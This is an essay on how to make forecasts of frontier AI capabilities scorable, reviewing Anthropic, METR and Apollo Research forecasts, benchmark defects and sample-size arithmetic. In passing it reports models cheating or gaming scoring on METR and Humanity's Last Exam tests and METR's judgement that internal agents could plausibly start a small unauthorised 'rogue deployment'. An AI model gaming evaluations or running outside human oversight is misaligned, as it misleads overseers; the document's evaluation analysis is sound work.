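In May 2024 Anthropic published a report on its tests of Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model. The tests had "yellow lines", warning thresholds set below the level of dangerous capability. If a model passed one, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it added stronger safeguards or designed a better test that showed the model was still below the danger level.

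The report included a rough estimate of the elicitation gap, assuming three more months of elicitation work and no more pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Staff put the chance of passing the autonomy line at about 30%, at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at 30%, and the cyber lines at 5%. These forecasts are unusually explicit for a developer's test report, and at first sight it seems one could score them in August 2024.

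The report said that the estimates referred to the current thresholds, but warned that these would probably change. In an online discussion, a reader asked how high such a probability would have to be before Anthropic treated a threshold as already crossed. One contributor replied that people might be reading too much confidence into the 30%. His own estimate allowed for much uncertainty about which thresholds the company would write for the next round. He added that other contributors might have been thinking of the current tests where those were more stable.

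A forecast can't be scored if the question doesn't specify which autonomy line the model has to pass, because people with the same beliefs about the model can give different numbers. Suppose two staff members both think Opus has a 30% chance of passing the current line. They also agree there is a 50% chance that the company will replace it with a harder line, which Opus would have only a 6% chance of passing. The one who has the current line in mind answers 30%. The other, who has in mind whichever line is in force at the time, answers 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 6% = 18%. If the line is replaced and Opus passes the old one but fails the new one, the event has happened for the first forecaster but not for the second. Because they are forecasting different events, the average of their answers isn't a forecast of either.

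In an October 2024 review, Anthropic mentioned that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy, tasks it called placeholders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the October 2024 version also turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing but no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

The forecast also depended on work that may never have been done. The policy required a new test every three months, but only of the company's most capable model, and by October Anthropic had assessed a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The question has no answer if nobody spent three months on Opus, and even if somebody did, the report does not specify how much effort would have counted.

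A version that a judge could settle might read as follows:

> Will Claude 3 Opus, as released and without further pretraining, complete at least half of the autonomy tasks in the test suite of 1 May 2024? A task counts as complete if the model succeeds in at least 2 of 20 attempts. Four engineers will work full-time on elicitation until 31 August 2024, with $200,000 of computing power. They may change the prompts, tools and agent software and may fine-tune the model, but not on the test tasks. An outside evaluator will keep a copy of the tasks, run the final attempts and announce the answer by 15 September. The question is void if the engineers work less than 80% of the planned hours.

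The staffing, money, dates and number of attempts are invented. The pass mark, a 10% success rate on half of the tasks, follows a common reading of Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic staff and outside readers disagreed about whether this was a yellow line or the threshold itself, so it is safer to state the number without the label. The question also needs to specify the number of attempts, because chance affects the result. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 26% chance of at least two successes in 20 attempts. With these details specified, a judge could have scored the 30% forecast that September.

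The weapons estimate would work better as several questions. A 30% chance of passing "at least one" line could mean four independent lines at about 8.5% each, or one line at 30% and others that the model had no chance of passing. Those beliefs call for different precautions, and a single yes-or-no question cannot distinguish them. It would also help to ask for a distribution over scores on a fixed set of tasks. If the company later moved the line but kept the same tasks, the distribution would still give the probability of passing the new line.

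The contributor instead wanted the estimates to guide research. He explained that high estimates suggest it is worth developing harder tests or doing more research on elicitation. He opposed making a pause depend on the estimates, because the yellow lines already included a safety margin and the link could distort what people estimated. A probability that averages over tests nobody has written yet is sensible for planning research, and becomes a problem only when someone wants to assess whether the planners are good forecasters.

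### The forecasting clause in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic later made such estimates part of its policy. The first version had required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish it, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal at the time, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary". The new policy replaced the fixed buffer with more general requirements, including informal estimates of how further development would affect performance on the same tasks.

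Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, has this requirement as the last of four parts of a comprehensive assessment, after threat models, tests and elicitation. It tells staff to make "informal forecasts" of the likelihood that further training and elicitation will improve test results before the next round. A footnote divides this into two estimates:

- how far widely available elicitation techniques may improve
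- how the model will perform on the same tasks when the next round begins.

According to the footnote, both are open research questions, and Anthropic will aim to improve the forecasts until people can rely on them "for risk judgments".

The clause provides much of what a scoring scheme needs by naming the same tasks and a rough date. But it does not require probabilities in a fixed form, publication, or a comparison of the forecasts with the results. Without that comparison, it is hard to see how Anthropic would have known whether the forecasts were improving. Anthropic also needed good forecasts for the policy's main test, which was whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques. People can't say which advances should surprise them if they have never checked their expectations against results.

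Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has no such clause. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 do not mention its removal, so Anthropic probably dropped it in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. Under the current policy, Anthropic sets public goals for its safety work and promises to grade its progress openly, and each risk report must discuss missed goals. The policy has no similar provision for predictions about capabilities, although it still relies on them. For example, one condition for the threshold on automated research is that Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

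At least one later estimate resembles the forecast for Opus. Before announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 people about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its agent software. For the previous model, the numbers had fallen after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen for Mythos Preview, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. If discussing what a question means changes the answers, the question was worded too vaguely. Anthropic does not appear to have published a score for these estimates or for the ones from 2024.

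### Tests that fail before the answer arrives

A well-written question can still fail if its test is defective. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers used for years to report progress. A model must fix a fault in real software, and it succeeds if its fix passes a hidden set of checks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. In one case the checks required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

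OpenAI also used an AI model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description, which means that those problems were in their training data. According to OpenAI, models trained on a problem are more likely to solve it, because training exposed them to requirements that the description leaves out.

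This would have made forecasting difficult. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so someone extending the trend would have expected about 87% by August 2026. Someone who knew about the 82 defective problems might have expected scores to stall below 84%, the highest possible score if no model could solve any of them. In April Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview. A judge could settle a question about that score but could not tell from it how much of the gain came from better programming and how much from knowing the hidden requirements. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the test, so a question about its next model would have had no official answer.

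Other changes are less visible. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI's page for its own results, Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its agent software in February 2026. "The score on SWE-bench Verified" therefore refers to several different tests. In June 2026 Epoch also released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43, so "half of the tier" now means 22 problems instead of 25. METR has also revised its suite of software tasks.

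Even published scores and test descriptions can change. Anthropic (2026) lowered Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after improved software found three more instances of cheating. The answer to "will it score above 53.0%?" would have changed from yes to no within two weeks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) first said that one test had a limit of one million tokens, then corrected this six days later to say that it had no limit. An evaluator who had relied on the stated limit in a forecast would have had good reason to object.

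A test can also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic used from the Cybench benchmark, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about frontier models. It has also stopped reporting the AI research tests whose scores have a fixed maximum, because they do not distinguish between recent models. Everybody can then forecast near-perfect scores and be right, so the results cannot be used to tell who is the better forecaster.

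Some questions depend on a model that is never released. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. Other questions are hard to settle because a release is only partial. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it had "released" the model.

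### Rules that keep a question answerable

The simplest protection is to freeze the test. The organisers store a copy of the problems, the grading software and the agent software, and the judge uses that copy whatever happens to the public version. They must also decide how to handle errors found later. If the original grading stands, the forecaster faces the same test as on the day of the forecast, but a defective check may decide the outcome. If the judge corrects the errors, the outcome measures the model's capability better, but the forecaster has to guess what the corrections will be. For a capability that matters to safety, it seems best to ask for forecasts of both the original and corrected scores, since the judge can compute both from the same run.

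Several further details belong in the question itself:

- which model and which agent software count
- how many attempts the model gets, and how much time and computing power
- which published figure counts if the developer revises it
- who decides disputed cases.

The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview shows why the agent software is on the list. On the coding task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with one set of agent software and a 427-fold speedup with another. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup, so a question about whether the successor will do better can't be settled unless it specifies the software.

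Questions should also depend on test results rather than a developer's announcements. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had definitely passed the threshold. Participants in a public forecasting question about which threshold Anthropic would claim to have passed first then had to debate whether the announcement settled the question.

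The organisers of that question had at least planned for missing information. The question would become void after six months if Anthropic stopped disclosing the information, permanently stopped developing new AI systems or ceased to operate. Every question needs a rule like this, and void questions are usually left out of the score. But leaving them out changes which forecast an evaluator has an incentive to report. Suppose an evaluator believes that a successor has a 40% chance of passing a hacking test. If it passes, there is a 50% chance that the developer will shelve the model and publish nothing, which would void the question. If it fails, the developer will certainly publish the result. The chance of a published pass is 20% and the chance of a published failure is 60%, so a pass makes up 20/80, or 25%, of the cases that count. The evaluator therefore gets the best expected score by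 forecasting 25%, despite believing that a pass is 40% likely.

If a question is voided when a model's release is cancelled, cancellations for safety reasons would remove the most alarming results from the record. Anyone who ignored the voiding rule would then think that honest forecasts understated the risk. Tying the question to the developer's first full internal test of the model, whether or not a release follows, avoids this. The judge then needs access to results that the developer may never publish. Such access was hard to arrange before outside evaluators began working inside AI companies, but it should now be possible at some of them.

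A forecast can be scored even if it must stay secret at first. A forecast that a model will soon be able to help with a particular weapon could be useful to an attacker, and a developer may not want competitors to read predictions about its next model. The evaluator can commit to such a forecast without revealing it by publishing the file's hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file. The hash reveals practically nothing about a long, unpredictable text. When the evaluator later publishes the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that no one has altered the forecast. The file should include some random characters, because otherwise a reader who knew the question and the wording could compute the hash for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

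Anthropic has already used this method for software security flaws, as a commenter pointed out in a discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post on Mythos Preview. It published hashes of vulnerabilities that it intends to disclose later. If a forecast is too sensitive ever to publish, the judge could open the file privately and release only the score, but the public would then have to trust the judge.

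## How well have evaluators and other forecasters predicted AI capabilities so far?

Few published forecasts of AI capabilities come with rules like these. A judge can still score some that don't, but usually has to decide several things the forecaster did not specify. The most detailed forecast by an evaluator is an upper bound that METR calculated for OpenAI's models in November 2025.

### METR's upper bound for OpenAI

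That month METR reported on its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate to be 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To assess whether models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months could be dangerous, METR also calculated how far the time horizon could plausibly rise by April 2026.

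1. METR resampled its past results many times, drawing tasks at random so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. Each resample gave a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models and a slightly different time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. For each resample, METR extended the growth into the future. It assumed that OpenAI had reached the measured level 60 days earlier, because the company could have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release.
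3. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a value that only one projection in forty exceeded.

Suppose one resample gives a time horizon of 3 hours that doubles every 120 days. After 150 days the projection is 7.1 hours, and the extra 60 days raise it to 10.1 hours. Other resamples start higher or grow faster. The 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR called a worst-case estimate. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and it used that figure as its final bound after OpenAI shared confidential information about METR's assumptions.

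The resampling accounts for uncertainty about the growth rate and the starting point but, as METR describes it, not for new models landing well above or below the trend line. The true chance of exceeding the bound was therefore probably more than one in forty.

METR also assumed that no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend. It was reasonable to state this assumption, but METR did not define how large an increase would count as unusual. If a model had exceeded the bound, METR could have replied that the trend had broken, and a judge would have had no rule for checking that claim.

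An earlier METR forecast had a worse problem of this kind. In its report on GPT-5, METR judged that further "incremental" development was unlikely to be dangerous, and it defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. The forecast was partly circular, because it would stop applying if capabilities grew faster than expected. METR recognised this and switched to a fixed period of six months.

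### Did the bound hold?

METR publishes its measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes the page's data file, which lists time horizons of 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Both are less than half of METR's bound.

Quantile loss, the proper scoring rule for bounds, gives METR a penalty of 0.025 × (13.4 − 5.9), or about 0.19. If the result had been 17.4 hours, the penalty would have been 0.975 × (17.4 − 13.4), or 3.9. An inflated bound of 100 hours would also have held, but with a penalty of 2.4. METR therefore scored well, but simply extrapolating from past trends would have done well too. When METR published the bound, it was comparing new models with two trends, one in which the time horizon doubles every seven months and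 a more recent one in which it doubles every four. Five months of growth from 2.7 hours gives 4.4 hours on the slower trend and 6.4 hours on the faster one. The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both fall between these figures.

But METR also meant the bound to cover models that OpenAI was using internally, which is why it made the 60-day adjustment. The evidence about those models is less reassuring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to Metavert, METR judged that the companies' internal frontier models probably had time horizons of 16 hours or more. METR gave no separate figure for OpenAI and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. If OpenAI's best internal model was at that level, its time horizon was already above 13 hours 25 minutes. The bound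 held for the models with published figures, but nobody outside METR and OpenAI can tell whether it held for the rest.

The tests were also barely able to detect a failure. In November METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical composite agent that did as well on each task as the best real model had done. This agent reached only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR excluded seven tasks that seemed faulty. A model would have had to outperform the composite agent to exceed the bound on the full set of tasks.

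### The yardstick changed

In January METR (2026) replaced the set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. The new suite measured strong models better. It also produced different results for the same models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, or 55%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%.

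METR stated its bound in terms of the old suite, but the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the new one, and there is no exact conversion between the two. Raising the bound in proportion to GPT-5's score gives about 21 hours, while using Opus 4.5's score gives about 15. Both conversions leave the two OpenAI models further below the bound, but a result of 17 hours would prove the forecast wrong only if the bound were 15.

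In March METR (2026) also corrected a statistical mistake. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finding the task length at which the rate is 50%. A term in the fitting formula had made all the curves slightly too shallow. This overstated the time horizons of strong models, and the correction lowered them by up to 20%. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours on 20 February and lowered it to 12.0 hours on 3 March, which took it below 13 hours 25 minutes.

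Several other choices matter as much as that correction. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduces Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model does very well on a few public AI research tasks. The treatment of cheating had a similar effect on METR's starting point in November. If METR had accepted runs in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gamed the scoring, and had dropped the seven faulty tasks, the model's time horizon would have been 5 hours 15 minutes instead of 2 hours 42 minutes. The bound, scaled in proportion, would have been about 26 hours. In a January post on the limitations of the measurements (METR, 2026), a main author on the original time-horizon paper wrote that many people overstate their precision.

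The frontier moved faster than OpenAI's released models. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The data file gives 17.4 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. This result does not count against the bound, which did not apply to Anthropic, but it shows that a bound for one company may be of little use for predicting what the most capable models will do.

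METR's longer-run trend did worse as a forecast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have accelerated since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite. Doubling every seven months would have taken the frontier to 3.3 hours a year later, and doubling every four months would have taken it to 8 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 61 hours. The paper's remark about acceleration was therefore more useful for forecasting than its headline figure, since the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of nearly four and the four-month trend fell within the confidence interval.

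### The conclusions about risk

METR concluded from its bound that OpenAI's models over the following six months were unlikely to speed up AI research and development more than tenfold or to manage "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and defends the resources it needs to run without human help. It therefore considered the risk of an AI takeover through such models very low, as long as the trend held.

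These conclusions depend on assumptions that checking the bound would not test. METR had to judge how long a time horizon would be dangerous, and how well success on tidy software tasks carries over to messier work. It reasoned that AI agents tend to do better on software benchmarks than in practice, citing agents that solve hour-long programming problems but make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. It also relied on statements by OpenAI that it had not verified, including that the company had not deliberately suppressed the model's capabilities. METR thought even 20 hours was too short for a catastrophe, so its conclusions could be right even if the bound failed. They could also be wrong with the bound intact, if a model with a time horizon of 6 hours turned out to be more dangerous than METR believed.

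In the report, METR also expected that models developed in the following six months would still fail more than half the time at certain tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. Its examples included writing a text-based adventure game from a specification and rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed all five attempts at the adventure game. By June 2026, however, agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. MirrorCode is a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code.

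Recreating a program this way resembles rebuilding the Flash game, so METR's expectation was probably too low for work of that type. The result does not clearly show that the forecast failed, because the tasks differ and the progress report does not link the result to an OpenAI model from before May. METR also found that agents remained much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, and its doubts about rogue replication rested mostly on those skills.

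The *Frontier Risk Report* provides the closest thing to an outcome against which to check METR's November conclusions. METR believed that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. This is compatible with the November conclusions, because starting a rogue deployment is easier than defending one, though it might have surprised a reader who remembered only the words "very low". METR had attached no probability to either of its two main conclusions, so nobody can say how much the later findings should lower its score.

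### A poll of METR's staff

In an informal poll, METR's employees also gave a 68% chance that the 50% time horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026. If the 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview settles the question, their forecast has a Brier score of 0.10 and a logarithmic score of 0.39. Lower is better on both, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and 0.69.

The threshold is 16 hours, the point above which METR does not trust its measurements. If the confidence interval for Mythos Preview is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true value exceeds 16 hours is about 60%, and a strict judge could decide not to count that as a yes.

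Later models make the decision harder. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure that model in June. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Metavert gives a third estimate, 71 hours, which excludes the runs with cheating. METR did not consider any of the three robust. If a judge answered no, the staff's Brier score would be 0.46 instead of 0.10. The resolution rule alone would account for that difference, regardless of how well the staff understood AI progress.

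### Apollo Research's benchmark forecasts

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025) made forecasts that are easier to check. It predicted the best scores for January 2026 on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research tasks on which a score of 1 corresponds to the level of a human expert.

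The researchers tested six statistical methods on past results for 38 models and chose one with two steps. The first step fits a straight line that uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. The second fits an S-shaped curve that converts the rating into a benchmark score. They ran this separately for "low elicitation", meaning simple agent software without much tuning, and "high elicitation", using the best publicly reported results.

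| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Date of reaching 90% with high elicitation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | no forecast |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best published score in January 2026 was 80.9%, so Apollo's high-elicitation forecast was about 6 points too high. The benchmark's maintainers also test models with a minimal agent that can only type commands. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 74% of the problems that way, so the low-elicitation forecast was 20 points too low. Apollo had expected an elicitation gap of 33 points between simple and optimised software, but the actual gap was about 7. Newer models apparently needed much less help from the software around them.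 Misjudging the elicitation gap is a serious error for an evaluator, because a regulator needs a good estimate of it to know how much to add to a low test result.

The date forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much more accurate. Apollo predicted that a model would reach 90% in March 2026, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview in April. Apollo was a little lucky, because its method could not have anticipated how the benchmark's defective problems, and their presence in training data, would affect the scores.

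On Cybench, by contrast, progress was faster than Apollo's central forecast. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used, eight months before Apollo's central date for 90% and at the start of its 95% interval. The full benchmark has 40 challenges, so if the model had failed the other five, its score would have been 87.5%, just short of 90%. Scores from January are hard to compare with Apollo's 66%, because developers ran different subsets of the challenges and allowed different numbers of attempts.

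No comparable outcome exists for the RE-Bench forecast of 0.73. METR includes five RE-Bench tasks in its suite, but it records whether a model passed each attempt, while Apollo predicted an average score. In METR's results, Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model in January, passed 40% of its attempts on average across the five tasks, while Opus 4.6, released in early February, passed at least 77%. A forecast for "the beginning of 2026" could therefore look too high or too low depending on which model the judge used.

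Apollo's researchers had warned that their forecasts did not account for models that use more computing power to reason before they answer, so some of them thought the estimates were too conservative. The estimates did turn out too low for Cybench and for simple agents on SWE-bench Verified, but not for optimised agents in January. The researchers had a fair idea of what their method left out but could not tell how much it mattered for each test.

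### Virologists and other outside experts

Outside forecasts give some idea of whether evaluators do better than other informed people. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a survey on AI and biological risk. It had surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on other forecasting questions. The median expert expected that an AI system would first match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting after 2030. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

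The experts were wrong by at least five years, but the model appeared so soon after the survey that they had mostly misjudged what AI could already do or was about to do. An evaluator who had been running biology tests every few months would have had a considerable advantage on this question. This is some evidence for relying on evaluators to forecast near-term capabilities, although nobody asked them for a forecast on the same terms.

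The mistake also affects the experts' risk estimates. They put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and said it would be 1.5% if AI reached capabilities of this kind. Someone who accepted these estimates and the experts' date for the capability would have planned for 0.3% until after 2030, instead of moving to 1.5% in 2025 on the basis of the test result. The test result doesn't confirm the 1.5% estimate, which could still be badly wrong.

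The institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In 2026 it wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is the organisers' early reading, since nobody can yet score the panel's many questions about 2030 or later. Still, it is consistent with the virology study and with the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters also expected slower progress on AI benchmarks than occurred.

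### Two forecasts that expected too much

People have overestimated AI as well. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a controlled trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Outside experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI.

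The programmers' forecast of how much time AI would save them was off by 43 percentage points, and the forecasts of the two groups of experts were off by 58 and 57. A forecast of no effect would have been off by only 19. After the trial, the programmers still wrongly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Anthropic's survey of its staff about what Mythos Preview could replace relies on similar judgements.

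METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes data suggesting that these models do speed programmers up materially, but METR no longer considers the method reliable. Some programmers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to make the work faster and did not want to risk doing it without AI. AI therefore probably helped less on the remaining tasks, and the true effect was likely larger than the data showed. Other programmers ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

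The 2025 forecasts may thus have been roughly right but about a year too early. In November 2025, METR cited the trial as a reason to expect practical usefulness to lag behind benchmark scores. That lag may well persist, but the trial is weaker evidence for it now that the slowdown seems to have gone.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. It had AI agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, but the best score that August was 74.9%. When the authors graded their 2025 predictions in early 2026, they found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario.

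They deserve credit for publishing the grade, since few forecasters do. But the 65% is not a proper score, because a scenario describes one course of events without giving probabilities for the alternatives. They could have thought this course was the single most likely one and still expected slower progress on average. They also chose which measures to include and how to combine them. To compare them with METR, a regulator would need them to state probability distributions for the same quantities.

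### The results together

The table lists the forecasts that have results and some that do not. The units of the scores and errors vary by row.

| Forecaster | Question | Probability, bound or estimate | Outcome | Score or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2025 | 50% time horizon of OpenAI's models by April 2026 | 97.5% bound of 13 h 25 min | 5.9 h among published figures; internal models unknown | Quantile loss 0.19 for published models |
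| METR staff poll | Time horizon above 16 h by the end of 2026 | 68% | 17.4 h for Mythos Preview, beyond the reliable range | Brier score 0.10 if the judge accepts it |
| Apollo Research | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026, high elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Apollo Research | The same, low elicitation | 54% | About 74% | 20 points too low |
| Apollo Research | Date of 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | April 2026 | 1 month too early |
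| Apollo Research | Date of 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | Probably April 2026 or earlier | About 8 months too late |
| Apollo Research | RE-Bench, January 2026, low elicitation | 0.73 | No comparable result | None |
| Biology and biosecurity experts | When AI matches top virologists on a test | After 2030 | By April 2025 | At least 5 years too late |
| Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel | Various benchmarks and milestones | Varies | Mostly open | None yet; organisers see underestimation |
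| Programmers in METR's trial | Change in working time with AI | 24% less | 19% more | 43 points |
| Economics and machine learning experts | The same | 39% and 38% less | 19% more | 58 and 57 points |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.9% | 10 points too high |

Anthropic's 30% estimates for Claude 3 Opus are missing because nobody can settle what they referred to.

Most of the large errors in forecasts of test results were underestimates. Progress exceeded the virology experts' forecasts, Apollo's forecasts for Cybench and for simple programming agents, and the seven-month trend. The main exceptions were forecasts of the top scores on SWE-bench Verified, which defective problems held down for a while. The largest overestimates were about how much AI would help experienced people in their daily work.

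If this pattern is real, it matters for judgements of danger, because an evaluator has to predict both what a model can do and how much that will affect the world. An evaluator who underestimates the first and overestimates the second could reach a sensible verdict by accident, and correcting only one of the mistakes would then make the verdict wrong. A scoring scheme should therefore include trials with people as well as benchmarks.

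The evidence for the pattern is thin, partly because surprising results attract attention. The developer trial became well known because AI slowed people down when nearly everyone expected the opposite, and the virology study did because the experts' forecasts were so inaccurate. Unsurprising forecasts that came true are harder to find, and organisations have little reason to publish private forecasts that failed. Several rows also depend on the same few models. Mythos Preview alone determined the results of both of Apollo's date forecasts and the METR staff poll, so all three would have changed if Anthropic had delayed it by six months.

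METR and Apollo Research are the only evaluators in the table, and they answered different questions. METR gave a cautious upper bound for one company, while Apollo gave central estimates for the whole frontier. Comparing a bound that nothing exceeds with an estimate that misses by 6 points cannot show which evaluator understands AI progress better.

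## How many forecasts does it take to tell a good evaluator from a poor one?

Even if METR and Apollo Research had answered the same questions, half a dozen results would not have shown which was better. Suppose a capability has a 30% chance of appearing, and one evaluator says 30% while another says 40%. If the capability appears, the second evaluator gets the better Brier score, so the less accurate forecaster scores better on 30% of such questions. The more accurate forecaster can be expected to come out ahead reliably only over a long run of questions.

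### The sample size

Suppose that on every question the event has probability q. One evaluator states q and the other states q + d. If the outcome is y (1 or 0), the second evaluator's Brier score is worse by

(q + d − y)² − (q − y)² = d² + 2d(q − y)

On average y equals q, so the average gap is d². The last term varies with y, which gives the gap on a single question a standard deviation of 2d√(q(1 − q)). For q = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the average gap is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.092, about nine times as large.

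Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n. By the usual convention, a judge calls the first evaluator better only if luck would produce such a large gap less than 5% of the time, which means a gap of at least 1.645 standard deviations. For the judge to have an 80% chance of seeing one, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or about 2.49 in total. Setting d² equal to 2.49 standard deviations and solving for n gives

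n = (2.49 × 2√(q(1 − q)) / d)²

At q = 0.3, this is about 520 questions for an error of 0.1 and about 130 for an error of 0.2. Errors on rare events are no easier to detect. An evaluator who says 1% when the true probability is 5% underestimates the danger fivefold, yet detecting this takes about 740 questions with the Brier score. It takes about 470 with the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasts near 0% more heavily when the event happens.

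Contests with few questions often produce the wrong winner. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that when the true probabilities are near 50%, a forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his mathematics department's football forecasting tournament in 2010 by a margin of 0.002 and concludes that he probably got lucky. In a simulation from *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a post for the forecasting platform Metaculus, a forecaster with an average error of 6.5 points beat a perfect one about 24% of the time over 50 questions.

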